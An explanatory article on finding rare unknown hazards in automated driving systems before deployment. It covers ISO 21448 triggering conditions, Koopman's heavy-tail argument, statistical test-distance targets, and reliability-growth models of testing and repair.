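# Rare unknown hazards in automated driving and the cost of finding them before deployment

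## What is being searched for: triggering conditions and the heavy tail

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without human supervision. Its makers design it for particular roads, weather, speeds and other conditions, such as the streets of one city in any weather except snow. Engineers call these conditions its operational design domain. Before the makers deploy a vehicle without a driver, they try to find the situations within that domain that would cause it to behave dangerously. Many of these are easy to list, but others are so rare that a test fleet may drive for years without encountering them, and no engineer has thought of them. If there are enough of these unknown hazards, a vehicle can handle every hazard its makers know about and still be too dangerous to release.

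### How a vehicle with nothing broken goes wrong

Much of car safety engineering deals with parts that fail, such as a sensor that dies or a chip that overheats. The international standard ISO 26262 covers faults of this kind in a car's electronics. But a vehicle that steers by its own sensors can also cause harm when every component works as its designers intended. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers this case. Its current edition is titled "Safety of the intended functionality" (ISO, 2022).

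Perception software, which turns camera images into a list of the things around the car, may mistake a child in a yellow raincoat for a sign if the developer collected its training pictures in fine weather and away from roadworks. Those pictures will show plenty of yellow signs but hardly anybody dressed in yellow. The example comes from Philip Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* and has a real case behind it. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, recounts that his team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The system's developers had apparently not trained it in rain or in construction zones.

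The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body that rates cars, has measured a similar failure in human-driven cars with automatic emergency braking. For *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), researchers drove three models at 25 miles per hour towards a dummy crossing a dark test track. Under the brighter of two levels of added lighting, the Mazda CX-5 cut its speed by 84% on average when the dummy wore black. When the dummy had reflective strips on its limbs, in the pattern that road workers wear, neither the Mazda nor the Honda CR-V slowed at all. The Subaru Forester stopped in every trial but one. The institute could not explain why the strips had this effect. The Honda had earlier earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's night-time test, where the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers.

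In the standard's terms, the clothing is a triggering condition, a specific circumstance on the road that sets off a weakness in the system and so leads to dangerous behaviour. ISO calls the weakness a functional insufficiency. It may lie in perception, as with the raincoat, or in the specification, as when an uncommon road sign is missing from the document that sets out what the system must handle. It may also lie in prediction and planning. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described an example to the US road-safety regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*. Its software could wrongly predict the path of a towed vehicle that hung at a persistent angle and did not track behind the tow truck.

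A weakness can also cause no visible failure when its triggering condition occurs. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) considers a new kind of stop sign that a neural network has never seen. If the network misses the sign, the car may drive through. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also means stop, the car still stops. A test fleet could then pass the sign a hundred times without logging a failure.

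A hazard, as counted here, is one kind of triggering condition together with the dangerous behaviour it sets off, and two events with the same cause count as one hazard. (ISO uses the word more broadly, for any potential source of harm that the vehicle's hazardous behaviour creates.) An unfound hazard is one that the developer has neither met in testing nor foreseen by analysis.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

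The standard classifies every driving scenario by whether the developer knows of it and whether the vehicle behaves dangerously in it.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The search for rare unknown hazards is a search of Area 3. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the forerunner of the present standard, describes how scenarios move between the areas. When a tester finds a hazardous scenario, it moves from Area 3 to Area 2. Once engineers improve the system, or restrict where and how people may use it, the scenario moves to Area 1. Developers are to shrink Area 2 to an acceptably small level and support that claim with statistics. They are to shrink Area 3 as far as they can "with an acceptable level of effort", a phrase that does not specify how much effort is enough.

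ISO also suggests picturing the size of each area as the proportion of scenarios that fall in it, which can mislead. A thousand scenarios that each occur once a century may matter less than one that occurs every week, so a developer who has made Area 3 small by counting scenarios has not yet shown that the risk is low. The relevant measure is residual risk, which is the risk that remains from both known and undiscovered hazards after all safety measures.

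### Edge cases and corner cases

People who work on automated driving mostly talk about "edge cases" and "corner cases", but they disagree on what the terms mean. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) uses "corner case" for rare and challenging situations in general. In *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) define a corner case more narrowly as a rare combination of normal conditions, such as an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Designers ought to expect each of these conditions, and only the combination is rare. They define an edge case as a rare situation that needs specific design attention before the vehicle can handle it safely.

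An icy road with low sun is an edge case only if the combination affects the system in a new way. If the vehicle copes without any special design work, the combination is only a corner case. A light haze can be an edge case without being a corner case, because it may make the perception software fail even though a human driver would hardly notice it.

In 2019, Koopman's definition required an edge case to be rare. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) instead counts anything that training insufficiently addressed, however common it might look to a person. This makes sense because the software's exposure to yellow raincoats depends on the pictures its developers gave it, not on how common the raincoats are in the city. But the newer definition includes gaps the developer already knows about, such as snow for a system trained only in Arizona. As Koopman says outright,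 it also makes every mistake by a vehicle without an equipment defect an edge case by definition. "Unfound hazard" is the more useful term for anyone trying to work out what is still missing from a list.

### What "heavy tail" means

If all the hazards of a road network were ranked from most to least frequent, the rarest would form the tail. The tail is heavy if these hazards, each extremely rare, are so numerous that together they make up a large share of the risk. Many writers call it the long tail. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, describe the "long-tail challenge" as a critical bottleneck to achieving human-level safety.

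Two hypothetical sets of hazard frequencies show the difference. Suppose first that each hazard is half as frequent as the one before it, so the frequencies run 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. All the hazards beyond the tenth then add up to about 0.1% of the total, and a developer who has found the first ten is practically finished. Now suppose the frequencies also start with 1 and 1/2 but continue 1/3, 1/4 and so on down to 1/100,000. The hazards beyond the tenth then make up about 76% of the total, and those beyond the thousandth still make up 38%.

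The heavy tail here describes how often different hazards occur, not how severe each one is. The phrase is also commonly used when the harm from single events varies so widely that a few disasters account for most of the total. *Safety Engineering*, a text on managing the risks of AI, uses "tail events" in this second sense, for events with low probability and high impact. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so both kinds of tail can raise it, but either can exist without the other. A hundred thousand rare hazards that each dent a bumper would form a heavy tail in frequency but not in severity. A single familiar hazard, such as stalling on a railway crossing, may end harmlessly nearly every time and kill dozens once.

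The tail of road hazards is heavy because it contains many different outcomes, most of which nobody has encountered yet. Koopman's own illustration obscures this a little. He compares severe crashes to the grand prize in a lottery, a single rare and enormous outcome that a sample of a million tickets will almost certainly not contain.

### Koopman's two cases

Koopman presented the simplest form of the argument in a talk at a NASA workshop in October 2018 (Koopman, 2018, in *Software Risk and Autonomy*). He considered a test programme of a billion miles, which he put at roughly 25 round trips on every road in the world, and assumed that the vehicle would meet one unsafe "surprise" per million miles. How much the testing would help the developer depends on how many different hazards produce the surprises.

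| | Few-hazards case | Many-hazards case |
|---|---|---|
| Different hazards | 100 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each | 1 per 100 million miles | 1 per 100 billion miles |
| Frequency of all together | 1 per million miles | 1 per million miles |
| Average meetings with each hazard in a billion miles | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of hazards met at least once | practically all | about 1% |
| Miles per surprise after repair | no surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

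In the few-hazards case, each hazard appears once every 100 million miles on average, or about ten times in a billion miles. If these encounters are random, the chance of never meeting a particular hazard in that distance is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. With a hundred hazards, the chance of missing any of them is below half a percent, so engineers can almost certainly find them all and fix them, after which no surprises remain.

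In the many-hazards case, each hazard appears on average once per 100 billion miles, so a billion-mile test has an e⁻⁰·⁰¹, or 99%, chance of missing any particular one. The fleet still meets about a thousand surprises, as many as in the few-hazards case if the repairs wait until the end. But these surprises come from about 995 different hazards, of which only about five appear twice. If the engineers repair all of them perfectly without breaking anything else, about 99,005 hazards remain, and the average distance between surprises rises from 1.00 million miles to 1.01 million.

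That is very little improvement after a billion miles and nearly a thousand flawless repairs. It is also hard to predict, because the two vehicles look identical on the first day of testing.

The calculation assumes that surprises arrive independently, but on real roads they often do not. Koopman, Kane and Black give the examples of Halloween costumes and blizzards, which many vehicles in a fleet encounter on the same day. This clustering does not change the long-run average, but it means that one undiscovered hazard can cause trouble repeatedly before anyone has written a fix.

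### The known part and the unfound part

The same reasoning applies to a system that has plenty of known weaknesses as well. Its total risk is a sum:

total risk = risk from known hazards + risk from unfound hazards

Suppose a vehicle gets into ten dangerous situations per million miles, nine from hazards on the developer's list and one from hazards on nobody's list. If engineers halve the number from listed hazards, the total falls to 5.5, and if they halve it again, the total falls to 3.25. Even if they eliminate the listed hazards, one dangerous situation per million miles remains. If one in ten of those remaining situations ended in a critical mishap, there would be a mishap every 10 million miles. Koopman's working figure in 2018 was one per 100 million miles.

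Test results can hide this floor. A developer who reruns a fixed set of simulated scenarios until the vehicle passes them all gets a perfect score, but that score covers only known scenarios. Koopman, Kane and Black call this the "pesticide paradox", a term from software testing for the way the surviving bugs are the ones the tests cannot find.

The known part is also harder to reduce to zero than in the example. Waymo issued recalls over flooded roads, stopped school buses and freeway construction zones. In each case, an earlier quick fix had failed, according to *Weekly News*, a mid-2026 newsletter on automated-vehicle safety.

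Engineers can reduce some of the unfound part without finding it, because a repair for one situation can also fix others that nobody has encountered. Suppose they retrain the software on yellow raincoats and it then also recognises yellow work vests and a child in a yellow costume. By the definition above, the three cases were a single hazard because they shared a cause, whereas they would count as three hazards if the retraining fixed only the raincoats. The number of hazards on a road therefore depends partly on the software, and a system that generalises well from each repair faces fewer of them. Koopman allowed for some of this in the abstract of his June 2018 position paper, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, where he wrote that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations "will help", though he did not expect it to be enough.

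### A hypothesis about the road

In Koopman's 2018 talk, the slide after the two cases is titled "The Real World: Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". The question mark is justified because the two cases are only arithmetic. They prove that vehicles with the same rate of surprises can have very different prospects, but they give no evidence about which case a real road resembles. The June abstract likewise says only that a heavy tail "could" make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. Eight years later, Koopman still writes that edge cases "are expected to be" distributed in this way.

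He expects it because ordinary things combine. A person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign fixed in the ground is a pedestrian waiting to cross, and the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the pole is not fixed in the ground, the person is a road worker, and the car should stay put until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent set of training data contains every element of both scenes. But just thirty such details, each present or absent, produce about a billion combinations.

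Most of those combinations are harmless, though. The vehicle handles them correctly without anyone having checked, which puts them in Area 4. A billion possible scenes may contain a hundred hazards or a hundred thousand, so developers cannot work out the number of hazards by counting combinations. To estimate it, they need a record of which hazards their test fleets have met and how many times they met each one.

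## Setting the target: how low the risk must be and how sure one must be

Whether too many hazards remain depends on how many a developer may leave. Someone must therefore decide beforehand what rate of harm is tolerable, and what chance of wrongly concluding that the vehicle meets that rate. The tolerable rate, for example a number of collisions per mile, is the acceptance criterion. The developer uses it to derive a validation target, which is a measurable test result such as a distance driven without a dangerous event, and treats reaching this target as showing that the vehicle meets the criterion.

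### The tolerable rate

ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), allows risk criteria to be stated in words or in numbers, but all four principles that it names are numerical, as Putze pointed out in *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023). The most familiar, a positive risk balance, requires the vehicle to prevent more harm than it causes. People usually take this to mean that it must crash no more often than human drivers do. GAMAB, a French abbreviation, requires the vehicle to be at least as good overall as a comparable established system. Minimum endogenous mortality compares the added risk with the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die. ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", requires the developer to keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

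The standard's worked example concerns automatic emergency braking. A car that brakes needlessly may be hit from behind, so the example requires needless braking to be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. The developer calculates the collision rate by dividing a year's rear-end collisions by the miles that all vehicles drove that year. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, observe that this benchmark is strict because most needless braking ends without a collision, but lax because emergency braking fails to prevent some of the collisions that the example assumes it prevents.

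In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman treats a positive risk balance as only an entry requirement. He imagines that driverless cars replace every American driver overnight and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Few people would accept that, so Koopman would set several limits at once, including no substantial rise in risk for any identifiable group of road users. A good result on one limit could not make up for a bad result on another. The proposal is sensible, but it is expensive because each limit needs its own evidence.

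### From a rate to a distance

Suppose that dangerous events arrive independently and at a constant average rate of R per mile. The chance of driving d miles without one is then e^(−Rd). A vehicle exactly at the accepted rate A gets through d miles cleanly with probability e^(−Ad), and any worse vehicle does so less often. If the developer will tolerate a chance of at most α of passing a vehicle that bad, the shortest sufficient distance satisfies e^(−Ad) = α, which gives

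d = −ln(α) / A

The confidence level is 1 − α. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the vehicle must drive 3/A without an event, where A is the accepted event rate per unit distance. This is three times the average distance between events at that rate. A test that permits one event must run to 4.74/A, and a test that permits two must run to 6.30/A.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for American road deaths. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article on their report, and found that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. Answering some of their other questions would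 take hundreds of billions of miles, and they concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

The required distance has hardly changed since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which gives 272 million miles. The latest official figure, from NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which gives 294 million. The distance increases as the rate falls because a driverless car must travel further to prove that it matches safer human drivers. The annual rate is the fairer benchmark, since first-half rates tend to be lower than full-year rates (in 2025, 1.05 for the first half and 1.10 for the year).

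The death rate varies more by state than by year. At Rhode Island's estimated 2025 rate of 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance is 637 million miles, while at New Mexico's rate of 1.59 it is 188 million. A driverless fleet in Massachusetts, where the rate is 0.57, could meet the national average and still kill people almost twice as often as local drivers do.

Koopman's extra limits require even more test driving. He cites 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022. NHTSA counted 42,721 road deaths that year, or 1.34 per 100 million miles, so the rate for pedestrians was about 0.24. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars kill pedestrians no more often than that, a fleet would have to drive about 1.27 billion miles without killing one.

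### How sure is sure enough

ISO 21448 sets no minimum confidence level, but its example uses 67%. Betschinske and colleagues write that raising this to 99% multiplies the required distance by 4.6. The distance is proportional to −ln(1 − confidence), so the factor is ln(0.01)/ln(0.33), or about 4.2. The figure of 4.6 is −ln(0.01), which is the correct factor only if the baseline is about 63% confidence, where −ln(1 − confidence) equals 1.

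The table applies the formula to the 2025 death rate. The last two columns give the chance that a vehicle safer than the target passes, which is α^(1/m) if the vehicle is m times as safe.

| Confidence | Miles without a death | Twice as safe: chance of passing | Ten times as safe: chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 101 million | 57% | 90% |
| 90% | 209 million | 32% | 79% |
| 95% | 272 million | 22% | 74% |
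| 99% | 419 million | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 628 million | 3% | 50% |

A car that kills half as often as human drivers would fail the 95% confidence test nearly four times out of five. Raising the confidence level keeps more unsafe vehicles off the road, but it also rejects more safe ones. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs a vehicle many times safer than the criterion.

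A confidence level of 95% means that a vehicle no better than the accepted rate would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean the vehicle has a 95% probability of being safe enough, because that probability also depends on what one believed about the vehicle before the test.

### After a failure

A test that permits no deaths fails at the first death. After engineers repair the vehicle, the mile count restarts at zero, because the earlier miles were driven with different software and the repair may have broken something that used to work. Extending the failed test until the figures look acceptable would be invalid even if the vehicle were unchanged, because it would give a bad vehicle more chances to pass by luck and raise the probability of wrongly passing it above α.

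Restarting the test after each repair is bearable if the repair makes the next attempt noticeably more likely to succeed. In Koopman's two cases, both vehicles start with one surprise per million miles. If the tolerable rate is one per 10 million, each vehicle must drive 30 million miles without a surprise. At first, both fail after about a million miles. In the few-hazards case, each repair removes 1% of the original rate, so ninety repairs bring the vehicle down to the tolerable rate and ten more bring it to zero. In the many-hazards case, each repair removes only 0.001% of the original rate, so even after ninety repairs the chance of driving 30 million miles without a surprise is about one in ten trillion.

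Restarts also weaken the guarantee, because the 5% applies to each attempt separately. If a vehicle is exactly at the accepted rate and its repairs make no measurable difference, as happens with a heavy tail, it has a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once in fourteen attempts. Anyone judging a successful test should ask how many failed attempts came before it.

### Demonstration and discovery

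Showing that the total rate of hazards is low is a different task from lowering it, although both involve test driving. If hazards occur independently at rates r₁, r₂, …, the chance of meeting none of them in d miles is e^(−r₁d) × e^(−r₂d) × …, which equals e^(−Rd), where R is the sum of the rates. This chance depends on R but not on the number of hazards, so a vehicle with 100,000 very rare hazards is as likely to pass the test as a vehicle with a single common one, provided that R is the same. The test-distance formula therefore needs no assumption about the tail of rare hazards.

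Discovery depends on the tail almost entirely, as it did in Koopman's two cases. RAND's 275 million miles is thus the cost of proof for a car that is already safe enough, and it gives no idea of how far a car must drive in order to become safe. A successful demonstration does not even contribute to the search for fatal hazards, because a test without a death has, by definition, not run into one with fatal results. (Near misses along the way may still reveal something.)

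A vehicle with a hundred thousand undiscovered hazards should still pass if together they are rare enough. The problem arises when their combined rate is too high and the only plan for reducing it is to find the hazards by driving.

### Ten ways to drive less

The formula gives such long distances that researchers have proposed many ways to avoid driving them. Betschinske and colleagues, at the Technical University of Darmstadt, sorted the proposals into ten approaches and judged each on four criteria: whether one can calculate the saving, what could make the result invalid, which pieces are still missing, and whether it works without access to the system's internals. They describe their ratings as subjective.

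| Approach | Where the saving comes from | A main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposing the acceptance criterion | Counting dangerous behaviour instead of rarer harm | The factors may depend on one another |
| Decomposing the hazardous behaviour | Measuring the trigger and the response separately | Estimates from an older system may not carry over |
| Redundancy | Testing independent channels separately | Channels may share a weakness |
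| Lowering the required certainty | Accepting a larger chance of error | Hard to justify |
| Sequential testing | Continuing after an event | Easy to set up without the intended guarantee |
| Bayesian statistics | Giving credit for earlier knowledge | No standard way to turn knowledge into a prior |
| High-yield routes | Driving where trouble is likelier | No worked-out correction for the biased sample |
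| Extreme value analysis | Extrapolating from near misses | Results depend on how one measures nearness |
| Reusing recorded drives | Replaying old data through a new system | No validated conversion to new sensors |
| Scenario-based testing | Running chosen situations instead of miles | No agreed threshold for sufficient coverage |

The review concludes that all ten approaches have gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none can fully replace road testing. Decomposing the criterion, sequential testing and redundancy come closest, since they mainly lack guidance and practical examples. Even scenario-based testing, which the field widely expects to shape future practice, would probably still need road data to check its coverage. A unit of the car supplier Continental funded the review and provided some of its authors. Its negative conclusion is more persuasive because such a company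 would gain from shorter tests.

Extreme value analysis has the best reported results. In work that the review cites, Åsljung and colleagues used close calls in ordinary driving to predict collision rates. Their predictions agreed with traffic statistics and required far fewer miles than the standard test. But the method looks least dependable for hazards nobody has found, because it relies on collisions being more extreme versions of the close calls. A car that brakes a little late for pedestrians has a series of increasingly close calls, but a car that cannot detect a person in a yellow raincoat may have none before it hits somebody.

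### Decomposition: counting something more frequent

Needless braking is much commoner than injury from needless braking, so a tester can measure it in fewer miles. An annex to ISO 21448 connects the two by multiplication:

accepted rate of harm = rate of the behaviour × chance that someone is exposed × chance that nobody can avert the outcome × chance that it is severe enough

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the criterion is one injury per 10 million miles. Suppose also that when the automated car brakes needlessly, another car is following closely one time in ten, the following driver fails to avoid a collision in half of those cases, and one collision in five injures somebody. Then one needless braking in a hundred causes an injury, so the automated car may brake needlessly once per 100,000 miles. Testing for needless braking instead of injuries reduces the distance required at 95%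 confidence from 30 million miles to 300,000.

Putze, of the German Aerospace Center, argues that this formula handles the conditional probabilities badly and relies on the faulty assumptions that field data will supply them and that each dangerous behaviour leads to only one kind of harm. In her example, a car follows a truck carrying plates of ice. The car may fail to recognise the ice and follow too closely, or it may swerve when the ice falls and then hit a vehicle in the next lane or roll over. Putze replaces the single product with a sum over all triggering conditions, each with its own frequency and chain of consequences.

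The corrected version is also harder to use because it needs the frequency of the triggering condition. According to Putze, neither traffic data, proving grounds nor simulation can supply this. If a hazard has not been found, nobody can even write down the term. Counting behaviour at the level of the whole vehicle partly avoids the problem, because needless braking is counted whatever triggered it. The severity factors could still be wrong, however. An unknown trigger might cause needless braking mostly in dense motorway traffic, where a factor of one in a hundred would be far too optimistic.

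The second kind of decomposition applies to earlier steps in the chain of events. An emergency braking system may often predict a collision that will not happen, but its decision logic stops most of these false predictions from triggering braking. The rate of needless braking is the rate of false predictions multiplied by the share that triggers braking. A tester can estimate each factor separately, and two estimates at 97.5% confidence give a combined result with at least 95% confidence. This reduces the testing needed when false predictions are frequent and recordings from older vehicles can be used to estimate the share that triggers braking. Betschinske and colleagues point out that someone must then prove that the old recordings represent the new system, and no established method exists for that.

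### Sequential tests: continuing after an event

An ordinary test fixes its distance and the number of events it allows in advance. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets the tester check the results continually. The tester chooses the accepted death rate per mile, A, and a better rate, say A/2. After d miles with k deaths, the results are (1/2)^k × e^(Ad/2) times as likely under the better rate as under the accepted rate. This ratio rises with each mile driven without a death and halves with each death. With a 5% chance of error in either direction, the vehicle passes when the ratio reaches 19, fails when it drops to 1/19, and otherwise keeps driving.

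At the 2025 death rate, a vehicle with no deaths passes after 535 million miles, nearly twice the ordinary minimum of 272 million. But each death adds 126 million miles instead of forcing the test to start over, though five deaths in the first 95 million miles would fail the vehicle. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that to get below the ordinary minimum at 99% confidence, a tester would have to accept about a 92% chance of failing a vehicle that really has the better rate.

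Wald's arithmetic also assumes a single vehicle whose rate stays constant. Repairing a fatal hazard changes the vehicle, but leaving the hazard in place to keep the statistics valid means knowingly putting a dangerous car on the road. This objection is weakest when there are many hazards, because one repair then hardly changes the total rate, as long as it breaks nothing else.

### Bayesian priors: giving credit for what one already knows

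Bayesian statistics begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible accident rate, and revises it as miles accumulate. If the prior is flat, meaning that it treats all rates as equally likely, the required death-free distance is again exactly −ln(α)/A. A common alternative, Jeffreys' prior, puts more weight on rates near zero and lowers the requirement to 1.92/A, or 175 million miles at the 2025 rate. Choosing it removes almost 100 million miles from the requirement without any new evidence about the car. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to build real knowledge into another one.

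Well-founded prior confidence in a vehicle's safety could greatly reduce the test driving required. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that RAND's 275 million miles falls to 69 million if the assessor is already 90% confident that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than the target. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1, so the driving has to improve the odds by a factor of 2.1. A cautious calculation assigns the remaining 10% to a vehicle only just worse than the target, because that is the hardest kind of unsafe vehicle to detect. Driving d miles without a death multiplies the odds in favour of the safer vehicle by e^(0.99Ad), where A is the target death rate per mile. This factor reaches 2.1 at 69 million miles. Starting from even odds, the same calculation gives 273 million, so almost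 all of the reduction comes from the prior.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post by one of the researchers behind this approach, defends it by arguing that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, so ignoring them is unrealistic. That is a fair point, but precautions mostly deal with hazards that somebody has thought of. Being 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than the target means being 90% confident that all its hazards, including those not yet found, kill no more than one person in about nine billion miles. If the hazards have a heavy tail, that claim is what is in dispute. Bishop and colleagues warn that assessors may do sound mathematics on priors they cannot justify, and their method requires only a few constraints on the prior instead of a complete distribution.

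### One rate for every kind of road

The calculations so far have treated all miles as equally dangerous. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, notes that a vehicle can reach a low average by driving mostly in easy conditions, and that a safety claim based on that average may not hold when the mix of conditions changes. Suppose a car causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles on easy roads and 5 on hard ones. If 90% of its miles are on easy roads, its average is 0.95, which is better than that of American drivers, but if only 70% are, its average is 1.85.

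A companion paper, *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025), gives a stranger example, in which driving without an accident can lower confidence that the cars are safe. Five cars drive 500 miles in five kinds of conditions without an accident. Before the drive, the assessor expects 10% of future miles to fall in the most dangerous kind. The cars spend 127 of their 500 miles there, which raises the expected share to 23%. Because of this shift, the estimated overall accident rate rises from about 2.3 to 2.5 per thousand miles, even though the estimate for each of the five conditions falls. The assessor's confidence that the overall rate is at most 2 per thousand miles starts at 41% and drops to 36% after the drive in Popov's model. It rises to 56% in a model with a single rate and to 54% by the conservative method of Bishop and colleagues.

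Popov acknowledges that the example is contrived, and it depends on using test miles to revise the forecast of where customers will travel. Developers choose their test routes, so difficult test routes don't necessarily mean that customers will travel difficult ones. The simpler objection to a single rate per mile still holds, because the rate means little unless the test miles resemble those driven after deployment.

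The obvious remedy is to require a fleet to meet the accepted rate in each condition separately, which would take far more driving. If heavy rain makes up 1% of a fleet's driving, the fleet would have to drive about 27 billion miles in ordinary service to accumulate the 272 million miles in heavy rain given by the formula.

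## Calculating how fast testing and repair lower the risk

The test-distance formula applies to a car that stays the same throughout the test. In a search for hazards, the car keeps changing because engineers fix the problems the test fleet encounters and then resume testing. Aerospace engineers call this "fly-fix-fly", and Koopman, Kane and Black say in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* that it works best on a system that is nearly perfect at the start. Most of the theory below comes from software engineers, who have been calculating the effect of repeated testing and repair for decades. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) maps the problems of driverless-vehicle testing onto those of software testing.

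### The discovery-and-repair model

Suppose the fleet meets hazard i at random, at an average rate of L_i per mile, and engineers repair it perfectly the first time. The chance that the hazard is still unfound after m miles is e^(−L_i m). Until then it adds L_i to the rate of dangerous surprises, and afterwards it adds nothing, so its expected contribution after m miles is L_i e^(−L_i m). The sum over all hazards is the expected unfound rate:

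R(m) = Σ L_i e^(−L_i m)

The discovery curve plots the number of different hazards found against test miles. Its expected height is

D(m) = Σ (1 − e^(−L_i m))

Differentiating each term gives L_i e^(−L_i m), so the slope of the discovery curve is exactly R(m). If every repair works, every surprise comes from a new hazard, so the list of hazards grows as fast as the fleet meets surprises. If the list is still growing quickly, the car is still dangerous, however many repairs have been made.

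The formula agrees with Koopman's two cases. After a billion miles, the expected rate R is one surprise per 22 billion miles in the few-hazards case and one per 1.01 million miles in the many-hazards case. By then the discovery curve has flattened in the first case but is still rising in almost a straight line in the second.

### A power-law tail

Real hazards will occur at different rates. A common way to describe a heavy tail is a power law, in which the number of hazards with rates above L is C × L^(−a), where C is a constant and a is between 0 and 1. A larger a means a heavier tail. If a reached 1, the rates of the rarest hazards would add up to infinity.

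The number of hazards with rates between L and L + dL is then aC × L^(−a−1) dL. Each contributes L e^(−Lm), so

R(m) = aC ∫ L^(−a) e^(−Lm) dL

Substituting x = Lm takes the miles outside the integral:

R(m) = aC × m^(−(1−a)) × ∫ x^(−a) e^(−x) dx

The remaining integral, from zero to infinity, is a number that does not depend on m. The unfound rate therefore falls as m^(−(1−a)), and the number of hazards found grows as m^a. Samuel Karlin proved the same growth law for tails that follow a power law only approximately. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, state his theorem for balls falling into urns and mention that species and words can be counted the same way.

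To cut the risk tenfold, a developer must multiply the total test miles by 10^(1/(1−a)).

| a | Relative frequency of the three commonest hazards | Miles to halve the risk | Miles to cut it tenfold | Hazards found by the time of the tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1, 1/32, 1/243 | × 2.4 | × 18 | × 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1, 1/4, 1/9 | × 4 | × 100 | × 10 |
| 0.8 | 1, 1/2.4, 1/3.9 | × 32 | × 100,000 | × 10,000 |

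Suppose a fleet has driven 10 million miles and now meets a new hazard every 100,000 miles. For that interval to grow to a million miles, the fleet must drive 178 million miles in total if a is 0.2, a billion if a is 0.5, and a trillion if a is 0.8. A trillion miles is nearly a third of the distance that all American vehicles covered in 2022.

The number of hazards on any road is finite, so the power law cannot hold indefinitely. Once the fleet has driven several times the average distance between encounters with the rarest hazard, the remaining risk falls exponentially, as it does when there are only a few hazards. With a heavy tail, that distance may be far more than a test fleet can drive.

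### Why the list grows while the risk barely moves

Testing tends to find frequent hazards first. After m miles, the fleet has probably encountered most hazards that occur more often than once per m miles, and those still unfound are mostly rarer than that. Repairing a hazard lowers the total rate by at most that hazard's own rate. Under the power law, the next hazard found has an average rate of (1 − a)/m, which is inversely proportional to the miles already driven.

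If a is 0.8, the fleet in the example has found about 125 hazards in its first 10 million miles. It meets a new surprise every 100,000 miles on average, and the next repair will remove an average of one surprise per 50 million miles, which lowers the rate by 0.2%. By 100 million miles the fleet has found about 790 hazards, and the average distance between surprises has risen to 158,000 miles. After more than 660 further successful repairs, the car still has 63% of the risk it had at 10 million miles.

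*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows the same pattern in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total running time on test grew 11.7-fold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew only 3.65-fold. A power law with an a of about 0.47 would produce that ratio. The failure count grew 3.25-fold, which corresponds to an a of 0.48. The mean times were estimated with a model fitted to the same failures, so the agreement between the two values is weaker evidence than it appears.

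Hardware engineers found a similar regularity earlier. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) traces the modelling of reliability growth to J. T. Duane's observations of aircraft accessories, published in 1964. According to the British Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS), Duane's postulate is that the cumulative failure rate, plotted against cumulative test time on logarithmic scales, forms a straight line. In the discovery-and-repair model, the cumulative rate is D(m)/m, which falls as m^(−(1−a)), so the growth rate that Duane's followers read from the line's slope is 1 − a.

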